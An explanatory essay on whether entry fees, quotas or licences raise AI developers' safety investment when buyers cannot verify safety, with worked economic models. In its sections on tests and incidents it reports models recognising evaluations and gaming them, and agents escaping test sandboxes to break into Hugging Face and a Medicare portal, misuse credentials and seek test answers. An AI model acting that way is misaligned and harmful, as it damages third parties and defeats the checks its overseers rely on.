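# How entry restrictions affect safety investment when buyers cannot verify AI developers' safety

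## The buyer's problem and the ways of restricting entry

An entry restriction is any rule that makes it harder or impossible for a new firm to start selling. Governments apply such rules to occupations such as doctors, lawyers and barbers, usually arguing that customers cannot recognise a bad seller. Economists have tended to stress the drawbacks. Atkeson, Hellwig and Ordonez (2012), in *Optimal Regulation in the Presence of Reputation Concerns*, note that entry costs are usually criticised for shrinking the market, since prices must rise to cover them. The same dispute applies to artificial intelligence. A company that buys an AI system can seldom check the developer's safety investment, meaning the money it spends or the delay it accepts to make its systems less likely to cause harm, so the buyer relies on the developer's reputation. The question is whether a fee, a cap on numbers or a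 licence for new developers would increase safety investment, and whether people would be better off.

Restricting entry can either encourage or discourage investment in safety. A careful developer bears costs that a careless one avoids, and it recovers them only if buyers keep paying it well. Keeping newcomers out may protect the profits that cover these costs. But it also leaves dissatisfied customers with fewer alternatives, so a developer loses less business by being careless.

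Bar-Isaac (2004), in *Imperfect competition and commitment*, reduces the matter to one comparison. A firm with a good name will keep paying for quality if

saving from skimping now ≤ value of a good name − value of a bad name,

where each value is the stream of later profits, discounted because later money counts for less. Suppose that skimping saves 25. In a sheltered market a good name is worth 50 and a bad one 30, so the firm gives up only 20 by skimping, and it skimps. A few more rivals cut the two values to 40 and 5. The firm now has 35 to lose and behaves well. With a crowd of rivals the values are 10 and 0, and it skimps again. (These numbers are only an illustration, and they hold the saving fixed, although a firm with a smaller market share may also save less by skimping.) A rule that removed rivals would therefore help in the crowded market and do damage in the middling one.

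In Hörner's *Reputation and Competition*, customers see only a noisy sign of a firm's effort. Disappointed customers can switch to rivals, and the threat of losing them induces good firms to work hard. But customers also leave good firms that have had bad luck, and some of those firms have to close. Wolitzky (2026), in *Competition with Imperfectly Observed Offers*, finds a clearer benefit from rivals. In his model the price is fixed, as in procurement on a set budget, and buyers pick the seller whose product looks best. A seller who skimps on quality is less likely to look best among many sellers than among few, so extra sellers raise quality or, where quality stays at the lowest level that buyers will accept, raise the chance of a sale. This result depends heavily on the fixed price, which rules out the price-cutting that reduces the value of a good reputation in Bar-Isaac's model, and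 AI developers can cut prices.

### What buyers learn, and what sellers hide

Economists classify goods by when buyers learn their quality. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, set out the usual scheme, which goes back to Phillip Nelson's 1970 work. Buyers can judge search goods, such as clothes, by inspecting them before paying, and experience goods, such as wine, by consuming them. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality buyers may never learn. The term now covers two situations. Sometimes the buyer sees the result but does not know what they needed. For example, a car owner may not know whether the old part needed replacing. The term also applies when the buyer knows what they want but cannot tell whether they got it, as when a shopper pays extra for dolphin-friendly tuna.

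Part of an AI system's quality is an experience good. A law firm, for example, will soon know whether a system drafts a decent contract. Safety investment is closer to a credence good, because a safeguard against a rare failure may leave no trace in ordinary use. The next section covers how much AI buyers actually observe.

The difference shows up in laboratory markets. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter had 936 participants trade credence goods for money under various rules. Competition among sellers lowered prices and raised trade to its maximum. But when sellers were free to supply less than the customer needed, they often did, so competition did not make the market more efficient. Letting customers recognise sellers they had dealt with before had little effect either. In earlier experiments with experience goods by Steffen Huck and colleagues, which the same paper reviews, both reputation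 and competition improved outcomes. Neither set-up is much like a large firm choosing an AI supplier, but the contrast is still a reason not to apply a finding about restaurants or wine to a quality that customers cannot see even after buying.

Buyers may not know how able a seller is or how much effort it makes. *Seller Reputation*, a survey by Bar-Isaac and Tadelis (2008), illustrates both problems with a company hiring consultants. If the company cannot tell how able the consultants are, the problem is hidden type, and the danger is adverse selection, in which the able ones may not offer their services at the going fee. If it knows their ability but cannot watch them work, the problem is hidden effort, and the danger is moral hazard, the temptation to shirk. AI developers can present both problems. One developer may have launched without ever building a serious testing programme, while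 another may have built one but rushed out its latest release without testing it fully.

The model of Atkeson, Hellwig and Ordonez lies between the two. Firms start out identical, and each decides once, on entering, whether to pay for high quality. Its quality is fixed from then on, so buyers face a hidden type, but one that the firm chose. The model is therefore useful for studying how a rule changes safety investment, but less so when a developer must renew that investment with every release.

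Here, a developer's reputation means buyers' shared estimate of the probability that it is safe. According to Bar-Isaac and Tadelis, how well reputation disciplines sellers depends on how uncertain buyers are at first, how fast they learn, how much the seller cares about future business, and how strongly demand responds to reputation. A developer's reputation rent is the profit it would lose if buyers stopped trusting it.

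### How a market unravels

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) is the classic account of what happens without such learning. Suppose half the sellers in a market offer a safe service, which is worth 100 to a buyer and costs 70 to supply, and half offer an unsafe one, which is worth 20 and costs 10. If buyers could tell them apart, both would sell at suitable prices, and one sale of each would create 30 + 10 = 40 in value.

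Buyers cannot tell safe sellers from unsafe ones, so they offer at most 60, the average of what a safe service (100) and an unsafe one (20) are worth. A safe seller loses 10 on every sale at that price and leaves. Buyers realise that only unsafe sellers remain, and the price falls to 20. The value from each pair of safe and unsafe sellers has dropped from 40 to 10, although no buyer has paid more than the service is worth.

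If a fraction *q* of sellers is safe, buyers will offer up to 20 + 80*q*, which covers the safe seller's cost of 70 only when *q* is at least 0.625. At a price of 70, the safe seller only breaks even, while the unsafe seller makes a profit of 60.

Akerlof's own example has no such threshold. In it, the quality of used cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and a car of quality *x* is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer. At a price *p*, only owners of cars worth less than *p* to them will sell, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2, which is worth 0.75*p* to a buyer. Buyers won't pay *p* for that, so no car sells at any price, even though each is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner.

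Both examples treat quality as fixed. Now suppose each seller in the first example can choose whether to become safe. Doing so adds 60 to the cost of a sale and 80 to its worth, so every seller should do it. None will, because buyers who cannot tell quality pay everyone the same price, and a seller who does not spend the 60 keeps it. This is the lemons problem, in which the uniform price leads good sellers to leave or never invest in safety.

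Free entry, in which developers keep entering until another entrant would expect no profit, makes the buyer's problem worse. At a price of 60, an unsafe newcomer would make 50 on each sale, so more of them would enter and average quality would fall further. In Atkeson and colleagues' model, high quality requires an initial outlay *C*, low quality costs nothing, and a low-quality input does the buyer net damage. Entry reaches equilibrium only when a high-quality entrant expects to earn *C* over its life and a low-quality entrant expects to earn zero. If buyers never learn anything about quality, both types expect the same earnings, so the two conditions cannot both hold, no firm invests, and the market shuts down.

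The same reasoning limits what an entry fee can do. A flat fee *F* changes the required earnings to *C* + *F* for a safe developer and *F* for an unsafe one. These amounts are still unequal, so the fee doesn't help if buyers learn nothing. It helps only when buyers learn enough for safe and unsafe developers to expect different future earnings. The analysis of safety investment made before entry shows how the fee works in that case.

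Akerlof lists several institutions that counter uncertainty about quality. A guarantee moves the risk from buyer to seller. A brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by not coming back, and a restaurant chain offers the same protection to motorists who are only passing through. Licences, such as those for doctors and barbers, certify a level of proficiency. He covers these remedies in little more than a page and does not test how well they work or compare them. He also warns early in the paper that such institutions can concentrate power, "with ill consequences of their own".

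In a case closer to the present question, he writes that outside investors in India were so likely to lose their money to dishonest promoters that they relied on a few established managing agencies. The agencies' reputation for honesty earned them a monopoly rent to the extent that their services were in limited supply. An entry restriction limits supply on purpose. Whether the resulting rent goes to honest developers or merely to early ones depends on the kind of restriction and on what buyers can find out.

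### When more safety is not more welfare

Welfare here means benefits to buyers plus profits and public revenue, minus external harm, which is damage to anyone other than the developer and its customers. It can move in the opposite direction from average safety. If ten developers each make one sale, with the worths and costs given above, and seven are safe, buyers offer up to 76, all ten developers stay, and the market creates a value of 7 × 30 + 3 × 10 = 240. A restriction that left only two developers, both safe, would raise the safe share from 70% to 100% but cut the value created to 60. Atkeson and colleagues find a milder version of this conflict in some of their cases, where a higher fee improves the quality of entrants but reduces output.

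External harm can reverse this conclusion. If each unsafe sale caused 100 of damage to third parties, the first market would create a net value of 240 − 300 = −60, and the restriction would be well worthwhile. A full assessment of a rule counts both how much safer it makes developers and how much scarcer it makes AI services.

### Four kinds of restriction

The simplest restriction is an entry fee, a fixed amount that every developer, safe or unsafe, pays on entry. For example, a developer might have to pay the treasury $20 million before first offering a model to the public. The payment itself leaves total welfare unchanged because the public gains what the developer loses. Atkeson and colleagues assume that the regulator returns the money to households.

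A compliance cost uses up resources, whereas an entry fee transfers money to the public. If each new developer had to spend $20 million worth of staff time on documentation that no official used to approve or refuse anything, the expense to the entrant would be the same as a $20 million fee. With five entrants, though, the fee would raise $100 million for the public, while the paperwork would consume $100 million of engineers' and lawyers' time. Atkeson and colleagues call burning money an inefficient substitute for a fee for this reason. They also suggest that a certificate that gives buyers no information might still improve welfare because it is costly to obtain. Their proofs, however, cover a fee that is returned to households. The case for such a certificate is weaker because its benefits would have to outweigh the wasted resources.

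A quota caps the number of developers allowed in the market. For instance, a country might let no more than five firms sell general-purpose models. A quota raises no money unless the government auctions the places, in which case the winning bids work much like a fee. Otherwise, the firms that hold the places keep whatever extra profit scarcity brings. Whether a quota favours safe developers depends on how officials allocate the places. In the model of Atkeson and colleagues, an entry cost can achieve anything a quota can, and it can sometimes raise output, which a quota never can.

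Under a licence standard, a developer must show a minimum level of safety or safety effort before it may sell. For example, a government might refuse a licence until outside testers have spent a set number of hours trying and failing to get the model to help with a cyberattack. Of the four restrictions, only this one treats safe and unsafe developers differently by design. It is also the hardest for the regulator to carry out, because the regulator has to measure safety or safety effort, which buyers cannot do.

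Real schemes combine several kinds of restriction. A licence that costs an applicant $20 million might consist of a $1 million fee, $12 million of paperwork and $7 million of testing that a careless developer would fail, and it might come with an unwritten limit on how many applications officials can process in a year. It helps to consider these parts separately before judging the scheme, because they have different effects, for reasons that later sections explain.

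The order of an analyst's questions matters because an early answer can make a later question unnecessary. The first question is what buyers can learn about a developer's safety, and whether they learn it mainly from accidents or from demonstrations of safety. If they learn nothing, a flat fee will not induce anyone to invest. The second question is when the investment takes place. A restriction may encourage a developer to build safely before it enters but weaken its reasons to stay careful afterwards, so the two effects need separate estimates. If the proposal includes a standard, the analyst should ask whether the regulator can measure safety well enough to enforce it, and which developers would fail. These questions cover only harm that buyers care about, so the analyst should next add harm to third parties. After that, the analyst should ask whether developers are racing to deploy first,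 since a developer that fears losing its lead may skimp on safety however valuable its reputation is. The analyst should then check the resulting prediction against industries that have already restricted entry. If the evidence supports the restriction, it still has to do better than audits, liability or compulsory insurance, which may produce the same safety without keeping anyone out.

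## Finding out what buyers can learn about a developer's safety

Suppose buyers think there is a 50% chance that a developer is safe. A bad-news signal is an event that only an unsafe developer can produce, so a single one lowers that estimate to zero. A publicised accident is an example if safe developers never have them. A good-news signal is an event that only a safe developer can produce, such as a demanding proof of safety, and it raises the estimate to 100%. Most real news is noisy, because both kinds of developer can produce it. If safe developers have a publicised accident in 5% of years and unsafe ones in 10%, an accident lowers the estimate only to 33%.

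An analyst can assess what buyers learn in a market by asking, for each source of news, whether the news is good, bad or noisy, how often it arrives, how late it comes out, and whether buyers can trace it to one developer. Whether news is good or bad matters most for predicting investment before entry, but either kind can be useless if it is too rare, comes too late or cannot be traced.

When accidents are rare, buyers learn little about a developer's safety from a year without one. Suppose an unsafe developer has a publicised accident in 10% of years and a safe one never does. If a buyer initially thinks a developer is 50% likely to be safe, a year without a publicised accident raises that estimate to 53%, and five such years raise it to only 63%.

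Suppose there are five developers, and buyers give each a 50% chance of being safe. Buyers then learn that one of the five caused an accident that only an unsafe developer could cause, but not which one. Their estimate for each falls to about 40%, so the other four lose as much trust as the culprit does. Developers that share a reputation in this way have weaker reasons to be careful after entry. The culprit also benefits if news of the accident is delayed, because it can charge a trusted developer's price in the meantime.

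### What developers publish about themselves

Developers usually release a new model with a system card, a document that describes the model's abilities, the tests it went through and its known limits. Buyers can trace a system card to one developer and can read it when they need it, but the developer decides what goes in. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they disclose. Most companies reported a wide range of tests on their flagship models, but often gave too little detail about their methods for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, and a model trained on the questions may score well for that reason alone.

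An outside evaluator can correct some of this, but only with the developer's cooperation. Wan and colleagues found that only some companies let outsiders test their models before release. The evaluator may also depend on the developer for money or future access, and so have a reason to be lenient. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which presents outside experts' grades of developers, draws on a company survey that now includes questions about evaluators' financial, governance and commercial ties. A mandatory audit could take the choice of evaluator away from the developer.

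Developers' safety pledges are also very weak evidence of safety if developers can drop them without penalty, because a careless developer can then make a pledge as easily as a careful one. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the index reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development near specified danger thresholds. Giving up money is harder for a careless developer to imitate. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model. Buyers can learn about the company's position on weapons and surveillance from that refusal, but not what it spends on testing.

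### Why a passed test may mean little

Passing a test is evidence that a model is safe only to the extent that unsafe models are more likely to fail it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. Suppose 95% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones pass a test. A buyer who initially thinks a model has a 50% chance of being safe should raise that estimate to 76% if it passes. If unsafe models learn to behave well whenever they recognise the test, so that 80% of them pass, the buyer should raise the estimate to only 54%, but a buyer who doesn't know about this change will still raise it to 76%.

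Models may also cheat on scored tasks. In July 2026, OpenAI was using the ExploitGym benchmark to measure how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. Its agents, models that act through software tools, escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's view that the agents were trying to steal the test solutions.

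The direction of the error depends on the test. A model that hides a dangerous ability looks safer than it is, and so would one that cheated on a test of safe conduct. Copying answers on a hacking test instead makes a model look better at the test's problems than it is.

Some tests are not run on the product that buyers use. In its technical report on the break-in, OpenAI explains that it had disabled certain safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' true abilities. It also claims that the safeguards in its commercial products would have detected the activity as unsafe. If so, the test was a poor guide to the risk that an ordinary customer faces. Similarly, Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A buyer learns from this that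 the model may be dangerous and that the developer added safeguards, but not whether those safeguards are adequate.

### Safety rankings and transparency indices

For the summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, seven outside experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. Each expert decided how to weight the indicators within each area, and the Future of Life Institute averaged the experts' grades on a scale from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

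| Developer | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 grade | Summer 2026 score | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | No |

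The five developers that answered the survey took the top five places. Careful developers may also be more open, or developers may lose marks for not answering. The institute acknowledges that it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice and cannot check what companies say about themselves. Even its expert graders could not assess one important part of safety investment, spending on protecting models from theft, because developers rarely disclose it.

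The letter grades also make small differences look larger. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use, so a high grade would not guarantee a safe product.

The index appears about twice a year. Its reviewers worked from evidence up to 3 June 2026, and the grades came out in July. OpenAI scored highest in risk assessment, mainly for its broad range of tests and its work with outside testers. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, report that by 26 May models being tested at OpenAI had reached the open internet and an internal team had noticed. OpenAI did not publish this until 26 August, so the reviewers graded its risk assessment without knowing about a serious failure in its test environment.

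Transparency indices measure how much a company reveals, whether or not its practices are good. In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by Wan and colleagues, developers scored 41 out of 100 on average, ranging from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney. The average was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. The 2025 edition used new indicators, so part of the drop from 2024 may come from stricter criteria, but some companies did stop disclosing certain information. For example, in 2024 AI21 Labs published how much computing power it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

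This index appears about once a year, and the models it assesses quickly become outdated. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists the models used for the December 2025 scores, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. By July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol.

The same company can fare quite differently on the two indices. DeepSeek failed on safety but landed in the middle group for transparency. OpenAI came second on safety but second to last in transparency among the six companies that Wan and colleagues had scored in all three editions. IBM, which scored highest on transparency, is not in the safety index. A buyer who treats either index, or an average of the two, as a measure of safety investment will make mistakes.

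### How late the 2026 incidents came out, and who traced them

The break-in at Hugging Face shows how hard attribution can be. The company recovered records of about 17,600 actions that the attacking AI agents took between 9 and 13 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) sets out what happened next. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that autonomous AI agents had attacked it, and OpenAI got in touch to ask whether it was affected. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attackers had used them, and realised its own agents were responsible. OpenAI admitted this publicly the next day, after what ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* describes as days of speculation about the source.

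For five days, buyers knew about an accident but could not tell which developer was responsible. Hugging Face had discovered the intrusion, but only OpenAI's own investigation traced it to OpenAI. A week after admitting this, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also used four accounts on four other services, but it did not name the owners. It published its full report on 26 August, three months after the first agents had reached the internet. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, writes that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

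In the Australian case, nobody outside OpenAI noticed anything for months. An OpenAI agent was researching medical spending for an internal test when it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. It retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released to the Australian parliament to date the events:

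- 19 June, Australian time: the agent enters the portal.
- 12 August at the latest, up to 54 days later: OpenAI's security team records the incident.
- 10 September, 29 days after that: OpenAI emails a mailbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible, keeps for security tips from the public.
- 19 September: the prime minister's office learns of the incident.

The government announced the intrusion on 24 September, 97 days after it happened. OpenAI attributed its delay between August and September to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The government caused some of the remaining delay, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's systems had failed to detect the intrusion.

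OpenAI found the Medicare incident during a review of past agent activity that it began after the Hugging Face break-in, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Incident counts are an unreliable guide to safety because they depend partly on how hard a developer looks. Suppose two developers each have ten incidents, and one searches its records and reports eight while the other barely looks and reports one. Buyers who count reports will favour the developer that did not look. An incident that a developer finds and reports itself is evidence of weak controls, but it may also be evidence of honesty. Developers have less reason to search the more buyers punish such reports.

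Neither OpenAI's incident nor a similar one at Anthropic is a bad-news signal in the strict sense, unless every leading developer is unsafe. Days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic disclosed that its own agents had hacked companies during tests, after engineers mistakenly gave them internet access. ITPro's *After OpenAI-Hugging Face, how do IT leaders need to change* reports that Anthropic, like OpenAI, had run these tests without its usual product safeguards. Anthropic also said that its newest model had stopped once it recognised that it was in a real system. Although the details differ, Anthropic ranks highest for safety and still had the same general kind of accident, so an accident is noisy evidence about which developer is safer.

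### Failures that strangers suffer

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face because it held the answers to a test, not because it used an OpenAI product. Shivam's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face* reports that the agents also used a coding environment belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, as a base for the attack. In Australia, the agent took aggregate health statistics and internal file names from a government agency that had no part in the test. Ministers called the impact relatively minor, and OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had accessed patient records.

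Other failures hurt the people who use the product. The Future of Life Institute notes that OpenAI and Google face lawsuits alleging that their chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm before the users died by suicide. A company would also be harmed as a buyer if an AI agent it bought deleted its records. Customers who learn of such failures have a direct reason to pay less or leave. When a developer's test harms a stranger, customers have a reason to do so only if they infer that the developer will be careless with them too, or if they care about the stranger. When incident databases mix the two kinds of failure, an analyst should separate them before estimating how much reputation a developer could lose.

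One organisation can be both a buyer and a stranger. Startup Daily's *OpenAI just won a 2nd Australian government contract* (2025) reports that the Australian Treasury had bought a one-year OpenAI service for $50,000, and that OpenAI won its second government contract as the only company invited to bid. The Australian government can therefore respond to the Medicare incident by buying from another developer, which most strangers cannot do because they are not customers.

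### Whether buyers pay for safety or leave after an incident

Economists often estimate the damage from bad news with an event study. They predict a company's share return from the wider market's return, subtract the prediction from the actual return, and add up the differences over the days around the news. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms* (2024) applies this method to five US financial companies and finds an average short-term loss of 21.04% after AI incidents. With only five companies, one or two bad cases can account for most of the average. The study also covers companies that use AI rather than develop it, and measures how investors responded rather than how customers did.

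Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) explains that comparing a company with its rivals in such studies can distort the estimate, because news about one company can also move the others' share prices. Suppose an accident lowers one developer's value by 10% and raises a rival's by 4%, because investors expect customers to switch. Comparing the two gives a loss of 14%. If the accident instead damages trust in the whole industry and the rival falls by 4%, the comparison gives a loss of only 6%.

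Procurement surveys are a more direct measure of how much customers value safety, but a purchasing manager can say that safety matters without giving anything up. A useful survey would make respondents choose between offers that differ in both price and safety record. Actual purchases are better evidence, if the buyer had a choice. The second Australian contract is not evidence of how much the buyer valued safety, because no rival could bid.

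Wan and colleagues found that IBM, AI21 Labs, Writer and Amazon, which sell mainly to businesses, disclose considerably more than companies that sell to consumers or to both. Business customers may demand more openness, though the researchers attribute the differences between companies mostly to how much each prioritizes transparency. Their scores also measure disclosure rather than safety.

The best available switching data come from Ramp, a US payments company. Its monthly letters include an index of the share of its business customers that pay each AI developer. The figures below come from Ramp's *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) for June, *Cracks in the AI thesis* for July and *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* for September. The August figures are the September figures minus the changes Ramp reports for September, and the October figures come from Inc. Russia.

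| Month in 2026 | Paying OpenAI | Paying Anthropic | Anthropic's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 39.5% | 42.4% | 2.9 |
| July | 39.7% | 43.5% | 3.8 |
| August | 39.5% | 43.6% | 4.1 |
| September | 40.6% | 43.8% | 3.2 |
| October | 40.6% | 44.8% | 4.2 |

These figures do not show a large loss of customers. Anthropic's lead grew by 0.9 points in July, when OpenAI admitted the break-in, but it had grown by 1.5 points in June, before either company had disclosed anything. OpenAI then gained more than a point in September. Its share did not grow in October, the first full month after the Medicare announcement, but spending on OpenAI grew by 2.1% that month, compared with 0.5% for Anthropic, according to Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026).

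Buyers also showed little sign of responding to the safety ranking. The share of businesses paying xAI rose by 0.94 percentage points to 4% in July, the month the company received its F. The share paying Mistral, which also failed, was still below 1% in September. The products differ in price and ability, so neither figure isolates the effect of a grade.

Lock-in does not obviously explain why customers stay. The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* quotes a Ramp economist who thinks the pace of AI development outweighs the usual forces that tie customers to a supplier. But the index could miss a response by customers. It counts a business that pays $20 the same as one that pays $2 million, and 1% of businesses provide 80% of the two developers' revenue. Many advanced users pay both companies, so a bank could move its sensitive work from one to the other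 while keeping both subscriptions. The sample is also mostly American and leaves out free use and many personal accounts.

Revenue growth after an incident is even weaker evidence that buyers do not care. If a developer's revenue rises from 100 to 110 in the next quarter, but would have risen to 125 without the incident, the incident reduced its revenue by 12%. Price changes complicate the comparison further. In October, according to Ramp, total AI spending among its customers rose by 1.65% while the average price per unit of text processed fell by 21%. A rival's growth does not show how much the developer would have grown without the incident, because, as in event studies, the rival may gain the customers the developer loses. If customers worth 5 in revenue switch to the rival, the revenue gap between the two grows by 10, twice the developer's loss. In this case, the obvious rival had also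 disclosed an incident of its own.

An analyst would learn more by comparing customers of the same developer. Whether a contract comes up for renewal just before or just after an incident becomes public is largely chance, so lower renewal rates or prices in the later group would be fairly good evidence that buyers respond to incidents. The analyst could also compare the responses of hospitals and banks with those of customers that have less to lose. Developers hold the renewal and price records, and a regulator considering an entry restriction could ask for them. Without these records, the analyst should make each later prediction twice, first assuming that buyers leave after an accident they can trace to the developer, and then assuming that they stay. If they stay, a developer loses almost no reputation rent by being careless, and protecting that rent from new entrants will do little to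 improve safety.

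## Predicting the effect on safety investment made before entry

An entry restriction affects a newcomer's safety investment by making entry more expensive and by changing how much buyers trust the developers that still enter. The model of Atkeson and colleagues covers both effects, so an analyst can use it to predict whether a fee will lead more newcomers to invest.

### How the model works

The model has many small developers. On entering the market, each one either pays *C* and is permanently safe, or pays nothing and is permanently unsafe. It then supplies a fixed amount of service, at no running cost, until it leaves. Each unit of service adds y(1) to total useful output, *Y*, if the developer is safe and y(0) if it is unsafe, where y(1) is positive and y(0) is negative.

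Buyers never see the investment. They pay for what they expect to get, given the developer's reputation, φ:

payment to a developer = [φ·y(1) + (1 − φ)·y(0)] × U′(Y).

U′(Y) can be thought of as the price of useful output. It is what people would pay for one more unit, and it falls as output grows. If y(1) = 1 and y(0) = −1, a developer that buyers think is 80% likely to be safe earns 0.6 times that price. At 50% it earns nothing, and below 50% it loses money.

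Developers leave the market at random at a rate δ, for reasons unrelated to safety, and discount later earnings at an interest rate *r*. They can also choose to leave. A safe developer stays because it expects its reputation to recover. An unsafe one has no reason to stay once its reputation falls to a threshold where it expects to earn nothing more. But if every unsafe developer left at that threshold, buyers would conclude that any developer still trading was safe, and an unsafe one would do better to stay. In equilibrium, just enough unsafe developers leave that the reputation of the remaining developers stays at the threshold.

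### Two benchmarks

If buyers could see the investment, they would pay unsafe developers nothing and only safe ones would enter. Entry would continue until a safe developer's lifetime earnings just covered its outlay:

y(1)·U′(Y) = C(r + δ).

With y(1) = 1, r + δ = 0.2 a year and a safety investment of $100 million, the price of output would be $20 million a year, which is the best outcome the model allows.

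At the other extreme, buyers learn nothing and the lemons problem shuts the market down. As explained earlier, no flat fee, however large, can create safety in this case.

### The two equations that determine quality and output

Between these extremes, news gives safe developers better prospects than unsafe ones. Let V_H(φ) be the lifetime earnings that a safe developer with reputation φ expects, after discounting, when the price of output is 1. V_L(φ) is the same for an unsafe developer. With free entry and a fee *F*, each kind of entrant just covers its costs:

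V_H(φ)·U′(Y) = C + F

V_L(φ)·U′(Y) = F

Here φ is the reputation of a new entrant. Buyers cannot tell entrants apart but know the overall mix, so φ is also the share of entrants that are safe. Dividing the second condition by the first gives a quality equation:

V_L(φ)/V_H(φ) = F/(C + F).

Subtracting it from the first gives an output equation:

[V_H(φ) − V_L(φ)]·U′(Y) = C.

The quality equation determines the safe share of entrants. V_L/V_H rises with φ under all the kinds of news that Atkeson and colleagues study, so a higher fee raises the safe share until all entrants are safe. Because demand does not appear in the equation, the safe share depends on the fee relative to *C*, not on market size.

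The output equation then gives the price. If a higher fee widens the gap between V_H and V_L, the price of output falls and people buy more. If a higher fee narrows the gap, the reverse happens.

### Why a fee that ignores quality still favours safe entrants

Suppose an unsafe newcomer expects to earn zero when there is no fee. If the government then introduces an $84 million fee, an unsafe newcomer expects to lose that amount, so fewer unsafe developers enter. Buyers know this, so they trust newcomers more and pay them more from the first day. Unsafe entry stops falling when this higher pay is worth $84 million to an unsafe developer, which offsets the fee.

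Safe and unsafe developers pay the same fee and get the same better start. If the better start is worth more to safe developers than to unsafe ones, safe developers come out ahead at the old price, so more of them enter and output rises. If it is worth less to them, they need a higher price to cover their costs, and output falls. The kind of news determines which happens.

### A worked example with bad news

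Under bad news, an unsafe developer has a publicised accident at a rate λ a year, and a safe developer never has one. An accident destroys a developer's reputation and it leaves the market. Until then, trust in both kinds grows along the same path, because every year without an accident is mild evidence of safety. The only difference is that an accident may cut an unsafe developer's earnings short, which has the same effect as a higher discount rate:

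V_H = ∫ e^(−(r+δ)t) y(φ_t) dt

V_L = ∫ e^(−(r+δ+λ)t) y(φ_t) dt

Both integrals run from entry onwards, and y(φ_t) is the expected worth of the developer's service after *t* years without an accident. Let l = (1 − φ)/φ, the odds that a newcomer is unsafe. These odds shrink by a factor of e^(−λt) over *t* accident-free years. With y(1) = 1, y(0) = −1 and r + δ = λ = 0.2, the integrals become:

V_H = 5[2 ln(1 + l)/l − 1]

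V_L = 5[2(l − ln(1 + l))/l² − ½]

At this value of λ, an unsafe developer has an accident about once every five years. These rates are illustrative. The table applies the formulas to several fees. Its third column also assumes that *r* and δ are each 0.1.

| Fee | Safe share of entrants | Safe share of developers in business | V_H | V_L | V_H − V_L | Price of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
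| None | 38% | 65% | 0.94 | 0 | 0.94 | 1.06C |
| 0.42C | 50% | 75% | 1.93 | 0.57 | 1.36 | 0.73C |
| 0.84C | 80% | 92% | 3.93 | 1.80 | 2.13 | 0.47C |
| C | 100% | 100% | 5.00 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 0.40C |
| 2C | 100% | 100% | 5.00 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 0.60C |

Without a fee, buyers trust newcomers so little that even a safe one loses money for its first 2.4 years. Many unsafe developers accept the same losses, hoping to reach the profitable years before they have an accident. With a fee of 0.84C, buyers' trust in newcomers starts at 80%, and newcomers make money from the first day.

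If *C* is $100 million, the price of output with that fee is about $47 million a year. An unsafe entrant expects to earn 1.80 times this amount, or about $84 million, and a safe one expects 3.93 times, or about $184 million, which in each case just covers the entrant's costs.

The better start is worth more to safe developers because they keep it. When the fee rises from zero to 0.84C, V_H rises by 2.99 and V_L by only 1.80. The price of output therefore falls by more than half even though every entrant now pays a fee, which is the opposite of what critics of entry costs usually expect.

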